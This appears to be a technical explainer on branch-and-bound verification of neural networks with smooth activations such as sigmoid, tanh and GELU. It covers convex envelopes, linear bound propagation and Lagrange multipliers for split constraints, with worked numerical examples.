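# Branch-and-bound verification of neural networks with sigmoid, tanh and GELU activations

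## The verification problem and what changes when activations are smooth

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets a requirement on every input from a given set, or finding an input on which it fails. Many of the strongest verifiers use a search procedure called branch-and-bound, which divides a hard problem into subproblems, computes a guaranteed bound for each, discards those that the bound settles and divides the rest. Most work on branch-and-bound concerns networks built from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(z, 0), whose graph has two straight pieces. Many networks instead use smooth activation functions, chiefly the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU). Branch-and-bound still works on these networks, but its guarantees are weaker.

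### Stating the problem

A network f takes a vector x and returns another vector. The user supplies a set C of inputs and a requirement on the output. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) combines the network and the requirement into one function h that returns a single number. Verification then means checking whether h(x) > 0 for every x in C.

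The standard example is the robustness of an image classifier. The network gives each class a score, and the class with the highest score wins. Take an image x₀ that the network correctly assigns to class c, and let C contain every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x₀ by at most some small ε. The margin function is then

h(x) = min over all classes i ≠ c of [ f_c(x) − f_i(x) ],

the lead of the correct class over its closest rival. The worst-case margin is p* = min h(x) over all x in C. If p* is above 0, no permitted change of pixels alters the classification. If p* is 0 or below, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

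Testing cannot settle the matter because there are too many inputs in C to check. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can only stay the same or move one step up or down on the usual 256-step scale, C contains more than 10^1465 images.

Other requirements can be put in the same form. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show how to encode a linear inequality on the outputs as one extra layer of the network, and how to encode "and" and "or" with maximum operations. To verify any Boolean combination of linear inequalities, it is then enough to find the sign of a single minimum, p*. A positive p* also measures the margin by which the property holds.

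### Relaxations, and what a verifier may conclude from them

Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant, the bias. It then applies the activation function to the result z, called the pre-activation. The activation functions make the problem hard. Without them, h would be linear (for one rival class at a time), and finding p* would be a linear program (LP), the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. Solvers handle LPs well even at large sizes.

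Verifiers therefore replace the graph of each activation over an interval [l, u] with a relaxation, a simpler set that contains it. They first compute this pre-activation interval, whose endpoints are proven lower and upper bounds on z over all of C. The crudest method is interval arithmetic, which pushes the input ranges through the network one layer at a time. For a ReLU whose interval straddles 0, the usual relaxation is a triangle in which the output lies on or above 0, on or above z, and on or below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u).

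A relaxation allows everything the real network can do and some things it cannot, so its minimum is never higher than p*. A relaxed minimum above 0 therefore proves the property, but one below 0 is inconclusive because the point that attains it may not correspond to any real input.

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verifier sound if every proof and counterexample it reports is valid, and complete if it also finds one or the other in finite time for every network. An incomplete verifier, which typically solves one relaxation and then stops, may return "unknown". Other papers use these terms differently. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats termination as separate from completeness, while Bunel and colleagues use "unsound" for methods that can only refute properties, such as searches for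 adversarial inputs.

Soundness is hard to guarantee in practice. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that complete methods often rely on sophisticated solvers whose heuristics may break soundness. Shi and colleagues found a suspicious result in an earlier study, which reported proofs for 96 of 100 images on a nine-layer sigmoid network, but an adversarial attack showed that at most 92 of the 100 could be robust.

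### Sigmoid, tanh and GELU

| Activation | Formula | Second derivative | Convex for | Concave for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid σ(z) | 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) | σ(z)(1 − σ(z))(1 − 2σ(z)) | z < 0 | z > 0 |
| tanh(z) | (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z)) | −2 tanh(z)(1 − tanh²(z)) | z < 0 | z > 0 |
| GELU(z) | z·Φ(z) | (2 − z²)φ(z) | −√2 < z < √2 | z < −√2 and z > √2 |

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z.

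Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped functions. They increase everywhere, bending upwards to the left of their single inflection point at 0 and downwards to the right of it. Tanh is a scaled and shifted sigmoid, since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1.

Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced GELU in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) as the average result of keeping the input z with probability Φ(z) and replacing it with 0 otherwise. GELU is nearly z for large positive z and nearly 0 for large negative z, so it resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner. But it is not monotone. As z increases, it falls to a minimum of about −0.17 near z = −0.75 and then rises. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) derives the second derivative in the table. Because φ is always positive, the sign of that derivative depends only on 2 − z², so the inflection points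 are at ±√2, about ±1.414.

Computing Φ is slow, so GELU is often approximated. *A Flexible Template for Edge Generative AI with High-Accuracy Accelerated Softmax & GELU* (2024) describes two common approximations, one based on tanh and a rougher one, z·σ(1.702z). Both differ slightly from exact GELU and from each other, so a proof about one of these three functions does not automatically hold for another.

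Engineers use smooth activations when they want gradual responses. *Verisig* (2018) verifies sigmoid and tanh networks that control hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a sequence while carrying a memory forward, multiply sigmoid values by tanh values at every step. The transformer models BERT and Vision Transformer use GELU. Shi and colleagues also verify a model from electricity-grid operation, checking whether a network's output plan for power plants satisfies physical constraints. The resulting computation contains sigmoids, sines and products. Chemical engineers train small tanh networks to approximate computationally intensive process simulations and then optimise over the networks.

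### Why ReLU splits run out and smooth splits do not

A split cuts a pre-activation interval in two and treats each half as a separate subproblem. Bunel and colleagues' running example shows the effect on ReLUs. The network has two inputs, each between −2 and 2. With z = x₁ + x₂, its output is

y = −max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0),

and the property is y > −5. Both pre-activations, z and −z, range over [−4, 4]. Interval arithmetic gives each ReLU a value between 0 and 4, and so concludes only that y ≥ −8, which proves nothing. Now split z at 0. Where z ≥ 0 the output is exactly −z, and where z ≤ 0 it is exactly z. Each side is an LP with minimum −4. The property holds, and p* is exactly 1.

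In any ReLU network, one split at 0 makes a ReLU linear on both sides, so it never needs another. With n ReLUs there are at most 2^n combinations of sides, each of which is an LP. Because this number is finite, a search that solves every LP must end with the right answer, which makes the method complete. The number can still be far too large to search exhaustively. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, and their aircraft collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations. In practice, their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs.

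Completeness also depends on the bounding method. *Fast and Complete* (2020) notes that linear bound propagation, which carries straight-line bounds from layer to layer and takes less computation than solving LPs, does not guarantee completeness when used naively, even if the search splits ReLUs. In the toy network, for example, the two ReLUs add up to x₁ + x₂ on the side z ≥ 0. An LP includes z ≥ 0 as a constraint and finds a minimum of 0 for this sum. A method that omits the constraint and minimises x₁ + x₂ over the whole input square gets −4, and splitting cannot improve this bound because every ReLU is already linear.

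With smooth activations, no finite number of splits turns the subproblems into exact LPs. The second derivatives in the table vanish only at isolated points, so no segment of these curves is straight. For tanh on [0, 1], the straight line between the endpoints runs below the curve by up to 0.082. Splitting the interval at 0.5 reduces the largest error to 0.014 on the left half and 0.023 on the right. Further splits keep shrinking the error, but it never reaches 0.

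That need not matter, because the property can still be proved if the error in the bound is smaller than the margin. If GELU replaces ReLU in the toy network, the true minimum of y is about −3.99975. After one split at z = 0, interval arithmetic on the side z ≥ 0 gives upper bounds of 3.99987 for GELU(z) and 0 for GELU(−z), so y ≥ −3.99987. By symmetry, the same bound holds on the other side. This proves y > −5, even though GELU is still nonlinear on both sides.

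The stricter property y > −3.9998 is also true, but the same bound misses it by 0.00007. Adding cuts at z = 3.9 and z = −3.9 is enough to prove it. Between 0 and 3.9 the output cannot fall below −3.9, and between 3.9 and 4 the small negative value of GELU(−z) raises the bound to −3.99975. The negative side is symmetric. The closer p* is to 0, the finer the cuts must be, and if p* is exactly 0, the bounds may keep approaching 0 without ever reaching it. Branch and bound still guarantees epsilon-completeness, which means that it gives a definite answer except when p* lies within a chosen tolerance of 0.

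Nobody knows whether any algorithm can always answer the exact question. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that settling this for networks with sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and a logarithmic variant of ReLU is equivalent to solving a problem posed by the logician Alfred Tarski, which has been open since the 1950s. Tarski asked whether a procedure exists that decides every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. With a tolerance, the verification problem is about as hard as it is for ReLU networks. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that one such version is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and GELU, even in networks only six neurons wide.

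### The branch-and-bound loop

The search keeps a list of open subproblems, initially just the original problem with its pre-activation intervals. In each round it takes a subproblem from the list, picks a neuron and a point p inside that neuron's interval [l, u], and creates two subproblems, one with [l, p] and the other with [p, u]. It then computes a lower bound on h for each. A subproblem whose bound is above 0 cannot contain a counterexample, so the search discards it; any other goes back on the list. The verifier can also evaluate h at actual inputs, and the search ends with a counterexample if it finds an x in C with h(x) ≤ 0. If the list becomes empty, the property is proved. Otherwise the search runs until its time limit, which Shi and colleagues set at 300 seconds for most of their experiments. Bunel and colleagues also give a version that computes p*. The lowest bound among the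 open subproblems is a lower bound on p*, the lowest value of h found so far is an upper bound, and the loop stops when the two are close enough.

Bunel and colleagues restrict their solvers to piecewise-linear networks but note that the branch-and-bound loop is generic. A ReLU is always split at 0, whereas a smooth activation can be split at any point inside its input interval. How much the split helps depends on how closely simple bounds can follow the curve on either side.

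## Convex and concave envelopes of sigmoid, tanh and GELU

The tightest convex relaxation of a curve over an interval [l, u] is the region between its convex and concave envelopes. The convex envelope is the highest convex function that never rises above the curve, and the concave envelope is the lowest concave function that never drops below it. If the curve is convex on the whole interval, it is its own convex envelope, and its concave envelope is the chord joining its endpoints. If the curve is concave, it is its own concave envelope, and the chord is its convex envelope.

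### Sigmoid and tanh

Let S be sigmoid or tanh. Both are convex below their inflection point at 0 and concave above it. If u ≤ 0, S is therefore its own lower bound on [l, u], and the chord is the upper bound. If l ≥ 0, the chord is the lower bound and S is the upper bound.

An interval with l < 0 < u takes more work, because the curve may bulge above the chord on the right and below it on the left. For the upper bound, picture a line hinged at the left endpoint (l, S(l)) and lowered until it rests on the curve. It touches at a point c on the concave side, where line and curve have the same slope:

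S′(c) = (S(c) − S(l)) / (c − l), with c ≥ 0.

The concave envelope follows this line from l to c and then the curve from c to u. The convex envelope follows the curve from l to a tangent point on the convex side and then a straight line to (u, S(u)). Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber (2022), in *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions*, call c and this tangent point tie points.

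The tangent equation has no closed-form solution for sigmoid or tanh, so software solves it numerically. Define

g(c) = S′(c)(c − l) − S(c) + S(l),

which is zero at the tangent point. Its derivative, S″(c)(c − l), is negative for every c > 0, so g only falls as c grows. At c = 0 it is positive, because a convex curve on [l, 0] is steepest at its right end. So g crosses zero exactly once (both functions level off, which eventually makes g negative), and the sign of g(u) shows on which side of u that happens. If g(u) < 0, the tangent point lies inside the interval. If g(u) ≥ 0, it lies at or beyond u, and the chord is the whole concave envelope. Schweidtmann and Mitsos (2018), in *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded*, handle this by replacing c with u whenever c is larger.

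Newton's method finds c by repeatedly replacing a guess c with c − g(c)/g′(c). The first guess must not be 0, where g′ vanishes. Bisection is slower but suits a verifier better. A line drawn from the left endpoint through a slightly wrong c crosses the curve, so it is not a valid upper bound. Bisection always keeps a value of c with g(c) ≤ 0, and the tangent to the curve there stays above the curve on the whole interval, however early the bisection stops.

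For tanh on [−2, 2], tanh(−2) = −0.964. Starting from c = 1, Newton's method gives 0.757 and then 0.770, which is correct to three decimals. The slope there is 0.582, so the concave envelope is the line 0.199 + 0.582z up to z = 0.770 and tanh(z) after that. Because tanh is an odd function, the convex envelope is tanh(z) up to z = −0.770 and the line −0.199 + 0.582z after that.

Between −0.770 and 0.770 both envelopes are straight and parallel, so the relaxation gap is constant at 0.398. Outside this range the gap narrows to 0.232 at z = ±1.5 and to 0 at the endpoints. At z = 0, where the neuron's true output is 0, the relaxation allows any value from −0.199 to 0.199.

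If the interval ends at 0.5 instead of 2, the tangent point at 0.770 lies outside it, so the concave envelope is the chord, with slope 0.570. The convex envelope still has a curved part, which ends at its tangent point near −0.244.

Since σ(z) = ½(1 + tanh(z/2)), the sigmoid's envelopes on [l, u] are those of tanh on [l/2, u/2], stretched horizontally by a factor of 2, halved in height and shifted up by ½. On [−4, 4], the straight part of the sigmoid's concave envelope touches the curve at z = 1.54, and the gap between the two envelopes at z = 0 is 0.199.

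Schweidtmann and Mitsos also prove that the tanh envelopes are once continuously differentiable, because the line and the curve have the same slope where they meet. The second derivative generally jumps there. In the example, it goes from 0 to about −0.75 at z = 0.770. They also prove that the slope is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its rate of change is bounded. Their bound for the convex envelope, 2 sinh(|l|), is 7.3 for l = −2. This is very loose, since the second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77 in absolute value.

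The envelopes are also strictly increasing. Schweidtmann and Mitsos deduce from this and the smoothness of each envelope that a relaxation of a whole tanh network, built by passing the envelopes through the layers, is once continuously differentiable. Ordinary gradient-based algorithms can then minimise it, whereas relaxations with kinks need nonsmooth methods or a linear approximation. Their own solver, MAiNGO, still linearises the relaxation at one point and solves an LP.

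### GELU

GELU's envelopes depend on which of its two inflection points, −√2 and √2, lie inside the interval.

| Inflection points inside [l, u] | Shape on the interval | Convex envelope | Concave envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, between −√2 and √2 | Convex | Curve | Chord |
| None, left of −√2 or right of √2 | Concave | Chord | Curve |
| Only √2 | Convex, then concave | Curve, then line to right end | Line from left end, then curve |
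| Only −√2 | Concave, then convex | Line from left end, then curve | Curve, then line to right end |
| Both | Concave, convex, concave | Line, curve, line | Chord |

If the interval contains only the inflection point √2, the construction for S-shaped functions applies unchanged. It depends only on curvature, so it works even though GELU falls before it rises. If the interval contains only −√2, −GELU is convex and then concave, so Wilhelm and colleagues compute the two envelopes of −GELU, negate them and swap them. In both of these rows, an envelope is the chord whenever its tangent point falls outside the interval.

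When both inflection points lie inside, the convex envelope has two tangent points, one on each side of GELU's minimum at z ≈ −0.75. With f for GELU, they satisfy

f(c₁) − f(l) = (c₁ − l) f′(c₁), with c₁ between −√2 and the minimum,

f(u) − f(c₂) = (u − c₂) f′(c₂), with c₂ between the minimum and √2.

The concave envelope is the chord. The chord's slope is always between 0 and 1, while GELU's slope is negative to the left of −√2 and above 1 to the right of √2. The curve therefore drops below the chord as we move inwards from either endpoint, and because it is convex in the middle, it stays below the chord there. Wilhelm and colleagues justify the result by noting that GELU decreases and then increases, but this is not enough, because a function can do that and still rise above its chord.

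On [−3, 3] the tangent points are at ±0.976. They are symmetric because GELU(z) − z/2 is an even function and adding a straight line to a function does not move its tangent points. The convex envelope falls with slope −0.077 from the left endpoint, follows the curve between the tangent points, and climbs with slope 1.077 to the right endpoint. The chord has slope ½ and passes through 1.496 at z = 0, where GELU is 0. The gap there is therefore 1.496, compared with 1.5 for the usual ReLU triangle, so on a wide interval the GELU relaxation is nearly as loose as the ReLU relaxation.

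### Envelopes compared with bounds built from the formula

General-purpose optimisation software can bound an activation without deriving its envelopes. It splits the formula into elementary operations and relaxes each one by rules that go back to Garth McCormick's work in the 1970s. These rules lose information when a variable occurs more than once, because they treat each occurrence as independent. The same loss occurs in plain interval arithmetic, for example with GELU(z) = z·Φ(z). For z in [−3, 3], Φ(z) lies between 0.001 and 0.999, so the product rule gives a range of about [−3, 3], while the true range is about [−0.17, 3].

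Schweidtmann and Mitsos compare four ways of writing tanh with exponentials. The formula 1 − 2/(e^(2z) + 1), in which z occurs only once, gives the tightest relaxation of the four, but this relaxation is still considerably weaker than the envelopes. On a test network with 47 hidden neurons, their solver needed 207 iterations with the envelopes, 933 with this formula and between 8,825 and 17,785 with the other three.

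Envelopes usually take longer to compute because each one requires solving for tangent points. Wilhelm and colleagues timed envelopes and formula-based relaxations on [−3, 3]. For the sigmoid, the envelope took 0.90 microseconds and the formula-based relaxation took 0.22. For GELU, they took 249 and 135 microseconds. They consider the extra time small compared with what a global solver spends on LPs and other subproblems at every step. They also measured relaxations of randomly weighted networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons, shrinking the input range from ±0.1 to ±0.0001. The envelopes gave tighter bounds throughout, and for most activations the gap shrank with the square of the range.

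### Straight lines in place of envelopes

Linear bound propagation works only with straight lines, so it bounds each neuron's activation function with one line above and one below, even where the envelope is curved. The chord is the obvious choice when the envelope is itself a chord. If any part of the envelope is curved, many lines are valid, and none is tightest at every input.

CROWN (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) uses tangents. On the concave side of an S-shaped function, its upper line is the tangent at some point of the interval, often the midpoint. On an interval that crosses 0, its upper line passes through the left endpoint and is tangent to the curve farther right, which is also the straight part of the concave envelope. DeepPoly (Singh, Gehr et al., 2019) avoids solving the tangent equation. When the interval crosses 0, it draws the upper line through the right endpoint and the lower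 line through the left one, both with the smaller of the curve's two endpoint slopes. The lines are valid bounds because the curve is at least that steep throughout the interval.

On [−2, 2], CROWN's upper and lower lines for tanh are a constant 0.398 apart, while DeepPoly's are a constant 1.645 apart. The area between the lines is 1.59 for CROWN and 6.58 for DeepPoly, compared with 1.23 between the convex and concave envelopes.

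The ranking is less clear on the asymmetric interval [−1, 3]. The table gives the heights of three valid upper lines at both endpoints and the midpoint.

| Upper bound for tanh on [−1, 3] | z = −1 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh itself | −0.762 | 0.762 | 0.995 |
| Tangent hinged at the left endpoint (CROWN) | −0.762 | 0.871 | 2.503 |
| Tangent at the midpoint | −0.078 | 0.762 | 1.602 |
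| Line through the right endpoint (DeepPoly) | 0.956 | 0.975 | 0.995 |

Each line is the lowest of the three at one of these points. The midpoint tangent gives the smallest area. A line's average height over an interval equals its height at the midpoint, so the upper line with the smallest area always touches the concave envelope there. On [−2, 2], this is CROWN's line. On [−1, 3], moving the tangent point slightly, to about z = 0.97, minimizes the worst-case error, lowering it from 0.683 to 0.645.

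A verifier ultimately needs a tight bound on the network's output, and neither measure assesses that directly. The output bound depends on how high the line is at the pre-activation where the relaxed minimum occurs, and this in turn depends on the later weights and on the lines chosen for other neurons. Zhang, Wu and colleagues make this point in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022). They found that measures applied neuron by neuron perform better on some networks and worse on others, so they define tightness by the output bound. Finding the best lines in that sense is a nonconvex problem over the whole network, and they prove optimality only in special cases. One is a network with no negative weights, whose output increases with every input. Over a box of inputs, the output is therefore largest at the corner where every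 pre-activation is at its upper limit, and upper lines that are exact at u give the exact maximum. Other methods tune the tangent points numerically for each property.

Researchers derived each of these lines by analyzing a particular curve by hand. LinSyn, by Paulsen and Wang (2022), needs only the activation's formula, which can have several inputs, such as the product of a sigmoid and a tanh in an LSTM. It first fits a candidate bound that is tight but may be slightly wrong. The solver dReal, which itself uses branch-and-bound, then checks the candidate against the exact function, and LinSyn shifts the bound if the check fails.

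An LP-based verifier can partly avoid choosing between lines by including several for the same neuron. With enough tangents, the relaxation comes arbitrarily close to the envelope, but each tangent makes the LP larger.

### The envelope of a whole neuron

Even exact envelopes of S treat the pre-activation z as a free variable, but in a network z = w·x + b, where x is the vector of outputs from the previous layer and each component of x has its own bounds. *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (Carrasco and Muñoz, 2024) derives the envelopes of S(w·x + b) as a function of x over the box defined by these bounds. It extends a 2020 result by Anderson and colleagues from convex piecewise-linear activations, such as ReLU, to any convex or S-shaped activation.

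The running example is a sigmoid neuron with two inputs between 0 and 1, weights 10 and 5, and bias −10. Its pre-activation z ranges over [−10, 5], and the one-variable concave envelope is a straight line up to its tangent point at z = 2.44. The inputs (⅓, ⅓), (½, 0) and (0, 1) all give z = −5, where the neuron's output is 0.007 and the one-variable upper bound is 0.370. The joint envelope gives upper bounds of 0.370, 0.250 and 0.007 at these inputs, respectively.

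A concave upper bound at x must be at least as high as the average output over any set of points in the box whose average is x. The point (0, 1) is a corner, so no other points average to it and the bound is exact. The point (½, 0) lies on an edge, so only points on that edge can average to it. The two ends of the edge have outputs of nearly 0 and 0.5, which average 0.250. The point (⅓, ⅓) lies on the diagonal, which reaches z = 2.44 inside the box, so the one-variable bound cannot be improved there.

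The general formula follows rays in the same way. Drop any input with weight 0, reverse those with negative weights and rescale, so that every weight is positive and every input runs from 0 to 1. The pre-activation is then smallest at the origin, where it equals b. Let ẑ be the tangent point of S over the neuron's full pre-activation interval. To find the concave envelope at a point x:

- If w·x + b ≥ ẑ, the envelope equals the neuron's output.
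- Otherwise, follow the ray from the origin through x. If it reaches pre-activation ẑ before leaving the box, the envelope is S(b) + (w·x)(S(ẑ) − S(b))/(ẑ − b), the same as the one-variable bound.
- If the ray leaves the box first, it does so through the face on which the largest component of x equals 1. Apply the same procedure to that face, which has one input fewer, to get the envelope at the exit point. The envelope at x lies on the straight line along the ray between S(b) and that value.

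Evaluating the envelope of a neuron with n inputs at a point thus requires at most n one-variable envelopes, although writing out the whole envelope could take exponentially many pieces. The same recursion gives slopes that a solver can use to build a linear constraint that cuts off a point outside the relaxation. Applying the procedure to −S(−z) gives the convex envelope.

GELU has two inflection points, so the theorem does not apply to it on every interval. It applies when the neuron's pre-activation interval contains at most one of them, after a reflection if that one is −√2. Carrasco and Muñoz list the sigmoid linear unit z·σ(z), a close relative of GELU, as concave and then convex, and propose to handle it by reflection. But Wilhelm and colleagues show that this function has a second inflection point near 2.4 and is concave beyond it, so reflection alone does not cover intervals that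 contain both inflection points.

Carrasco and Muñoz measured the volume between the upper bound and the function. With the joint envelope, this volume is 14% smaller than with the one-variable bound in the two-input example, and 30% smaller in an example with three inputs. They also computed pre-activation intervals in six small networks trained on MNIST handwritten digits. The networks had five or six hidden layers, each with five neurons except the last, which had ten. For each bound, they started from a rough LP relaxation and added up to 20 rounds of cuts from either the joint or the one-variable envelopes.

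With sigmoids, the joint envelopes hardly improved on the one-variable cuts. The two methods did equally well in the second layer, and in deeper layers their average improvements over the starting bounds differed by at most 2.8 percentage points. The gains were much larger for the scaled exponential linear unit (SELU), an S-shaped activation with no upper limit. In the sixth layer of one SELU network, one-variable cuts improved the lower bounds by 54% on average and joint cuts by 74%. Carrasco and Muñoz attribute the contrast to the sigmoid's limited range, which shrinks any improvement in a bound before it reaches the next layer. If they are right, tanh should behave like the sigmoid, but they did not test tanh.

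A tighter envelope may also not improve a complete search. *Deterministic global optimization with trained neural networks* (2025) reports that the joint envelope, implemented in an open-source global solver, often gave tighter relaxations and reduced both the iterations and the running time. But when the solver also used slopes of the relaxation to tighten variable bounds, keeping the pre-activation and the activation separate often worked better, because the solver could then narrow the pre-activation interval directly.

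## How a split enters the bound computation

Each pair of lines bounds a single activation, but a proof needs a lower bound on h. Linear bound propagation computes that bound by combining the lines of all the neurons. A split changes the lines for one neuron and the set of inputs the verifier must consider. If the bound computation doesn't account for the change in the input set, much of the benefit of splitting can be lost.

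### Linear bound propagation

The computation starts at h and works back to the inputs, one layer at a time. At each layer the verifier has an inequality of the form

h(x) ≥ Σ A_j v_j + c for every x in C,

where v_j is the output of neuron j in that layer, and the coefficients A_j and the constant c are known numbers. Suppose that neuron j has pre-activation z_j and that two lines bound its activation on [l_j, u_j]:

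m_j z_j + k_j ≤ v_j ≤ M_j z_j + K_j.

The sign of A_j determines which line to use. If A_j is positive, A_j v_j is smallest when v_j is smallest, so the verifier replaces v_j with the lower line. If A_j is negative, it uses the upper line. Writing A_j⁺ for max(A_j, 0) and A_j⁻ for min(A_j, 0), the substitution gives

- new coefficient of z_j: A_j⁺ m_j + A_j⁻ M_j
- new constant: c + Σ (A_j⁺ k_j + A_j⁻ K_j).

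Each z_j is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a bias. Substituting that sum loses nothing and produces an inequality of the original form, one layer closer to the inputs. The last inequality involves only the inputs themselves, h(x) ≥ Σ A_k x_k + c. If each input may differ from its value in x₀ by at most ε (a set known as an ℓ∞ ball), the minimum of the right-hand side is

Σ A_k x₀,k − ε Σ |A_k| + c.

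This minimum occurs at a corner of the box, where every input has moved by ε in the direction that lowers the sum. The verifier can run the real network at that corner to look for a counterexample.

Consider two inputs between −1 and 1 and two tanh neurons with pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and let

h = tanh(z₁) − tanh(z₂) + 1.6.

Both pre-activations range over [−2, 2], where CROWN's lines for tanh are −0.199 + 0.582z and 0.199 + 0.582z. The lower bound on h uses the lower line for the first tanh, which has a positive coefficient, and the upper line for the second, which has a negative one. This gives h ≥ 1.202 + 0.582(z₁ − z₂). Since z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂, the input x₁ cancels, and the minimum of this bound over the box is 0.039, which proves h > 0. The true minimum of h is 0.077. Interval arithmetic gives only −0.328, because it allows z₁ = −2 and z₂ = 2 together, which would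 require x₁ to be both −1 and 1.

The verifier needs a layer's pre-activation intervals before it can draw the lines for that layer. It computes them by the same method, treating each pre-activation z as the output of a smaller network. One backward pass gives the lower limit, and another pass for −z gives the upper limit. The verifier works from the first layer onwards because the intervals in later layers depend on the lines in earlier ones. In the first layer, the pre-activations are linear in the inputs, so their intervals are exact when the input region is a box.

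### The GenBaB loop

GenBaB, a branch-and-bound method by Shi and colleagues, first runs linear bound propagation on the whole problem. It starts the usual loop of splitting, bounding and discarding only if the resulting bound does not prove the property. It represents each subproblem by lower and upper limits on all pre-activations, together with the constraints from earlier splits.

In each round, the verifier takes a batch of open subproblems. For each one, it chooses the neuron whose split has the best estimated effect on the bound and reads the split point p from a precomputed table. On each side of the split, it records the constraint z ≤ p or z ≥ p and the neuron's shorter interval, draws new bounding lines for the activation, and computes a new lower bound on h.

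Batching matters because linear bound propagation consists mainly of matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) can perform for many subproblems at once. GenBaB keeps the pool in ordinary memory, loads one batch at a time onto the GPU and adjusts the batch size to the memory available there. The right size varies widely between networks. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), from which GenBaB takes its treatment of split constraints, used batches of 8 subproblems for a residual network and 4,096 for some smaller convolutional networks.

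GenBaB splits the value that enters a nonlinear operation, and several operations may share that value. In an LSTM, for example, the memory cell's value passes through a tanh and also enters a multiplication, so splitting its interval once tightens the bounds on both operations.

### Better lines and fewer inputs

The two effects of a split are easiest to separate in a network with one input and one neuron. Let h = tanh(x) + 0.1 with x in [−2, 2]. The property h > 0 fails on the full interval, since h(−2) = −0.864. It holds on the branch x ≥ 0, where the minimum is 0.1, so a verifier should be able to discard that branch.

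Before the split, CROWN's lower line for tanh is −0.199 + 0.582x. On the branch [0, 2], tanh is concave, so the lower line becomes the chord from (0, 0) to (2, 0.964), which has slope 0.482. This branch also excludes all negative inputs. The table gives the lower bound on h with and without each change.

| Lower line for tanh | Minimum over x in [−2, 2] | Minimum over x in [0, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Line for [−2, 2] | −1.262 | −0.099 |
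| Chord for [0, 2] | −0.864 | 0.100 |

The new line and the smaller input set prove the property on this branch only when used together. With the new line alone, the computation still minimizes 0.482x + 0.1 over the whole input range and finds the minimum at x = −2, which is outside the branch. The result is a valid lower bound, but it is too low to discard the branch.

Here the neuron receives the input directly, so the verifier could shorten the input range instead. This doesn't work when a pre-activation combines several inputs. If x₁ + x₂ replaces x, with both inputs in [−1, 1], all four numbers in the table stay the same, but the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 now cuts the input square along a diagonal. Each input still ranges over all of [−1, 1] in the remaining half, so no smaller box contains it. For a neuron in a later layer, the boundary z = p is generally a curved surface in the input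 space.

An LP solver can add the diagonal cut to its constraints, but ordinary bound propagation cannot use the cut because, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, the method bounds each neuron independently.

### Lagrange multipliers for split constraints

Wang and colleagues solve this problem by moving the constraint into the function being minimized. On the branch x ≥ 0 of the one-neuron example, choose a number β ≥ 0, called a Lagrange multiplier, and subtract βx from the lower bound:

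h(x) ≥ 0.482x + 0.1 − βx for every x in [0, 2].

Subtracting βx is safe because it is never negative on the branch. The verifier can now minimize the right-hand side over all of [−2, 2], which gives

0.1 − 2|0.482 − β|.

With β = 0 this is the old bound of −0.864. With β = 0.3 it is −0.264, and with β = 0.482 the slope is zero and the bound reaches 0.1, the exact minimum on the branch. Increasing β too far loosens the bound again, and β = 1 gives −0.936. But every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting β at any time without risking a false proof.

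In a deeper network, the multiplier enters during the backward pass. Suppose the pass has reached the pre-activation z of a split neuron, and z has coefficient A. The verifier makes one of two changes:

- for the branch z ≥ p, it subtracts β(z − p), so the coefficient becomes A − β and the constant rises by βp
- for the branch z ≤ p, it adds β(z − p), so the coefficient becomes A + β and the constant falls by βp.

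The pass then continues towards the inputs as usual. Because the multiplier can change the signs of coefficients in earlier layers, it can also change which of the two lines the verifier uses for neurons there.

*Beta-CROWN* develops the method for ReLU networks, where p is always 0 and the constant does not change. With smooth activations, the search may split the same neuron more than once. After two splits, a neuron may have to satisfy both z ≥ p₁ and z ≤ p₂, and each constraint can have its own multiplier.

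To find good multipliers, the verifier computes how the final bound changes with each β, takes a small step that raises the bound, and resets any negative β to 0. If the lines stay fixed, the bound is a concave function of the multipliers, so any local maximum is also a global one. Wang and colleagues take 20 steps per subproblem. Each step runs on a GPU and takes about as much computation as an ordinary bound propagation pass followed by a gradient calculation.

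In principle, the verifier loses nothing by not calling an LP solver. Wang and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks with fixed pre-activation intervals, the best multipliers and the best lower lines together give the same bound as the LP with split constraints. The proof uses LP duality, by which the minimum of a feasible LP equals the best lower bound that multipliers on its constraints can give. Duality also covers smooth activations once the verifier has fixed one upper and one lower line per neuron. Twenty steps may stop short of the optimum, which leaves the bound somewhat weaker than the LP's.

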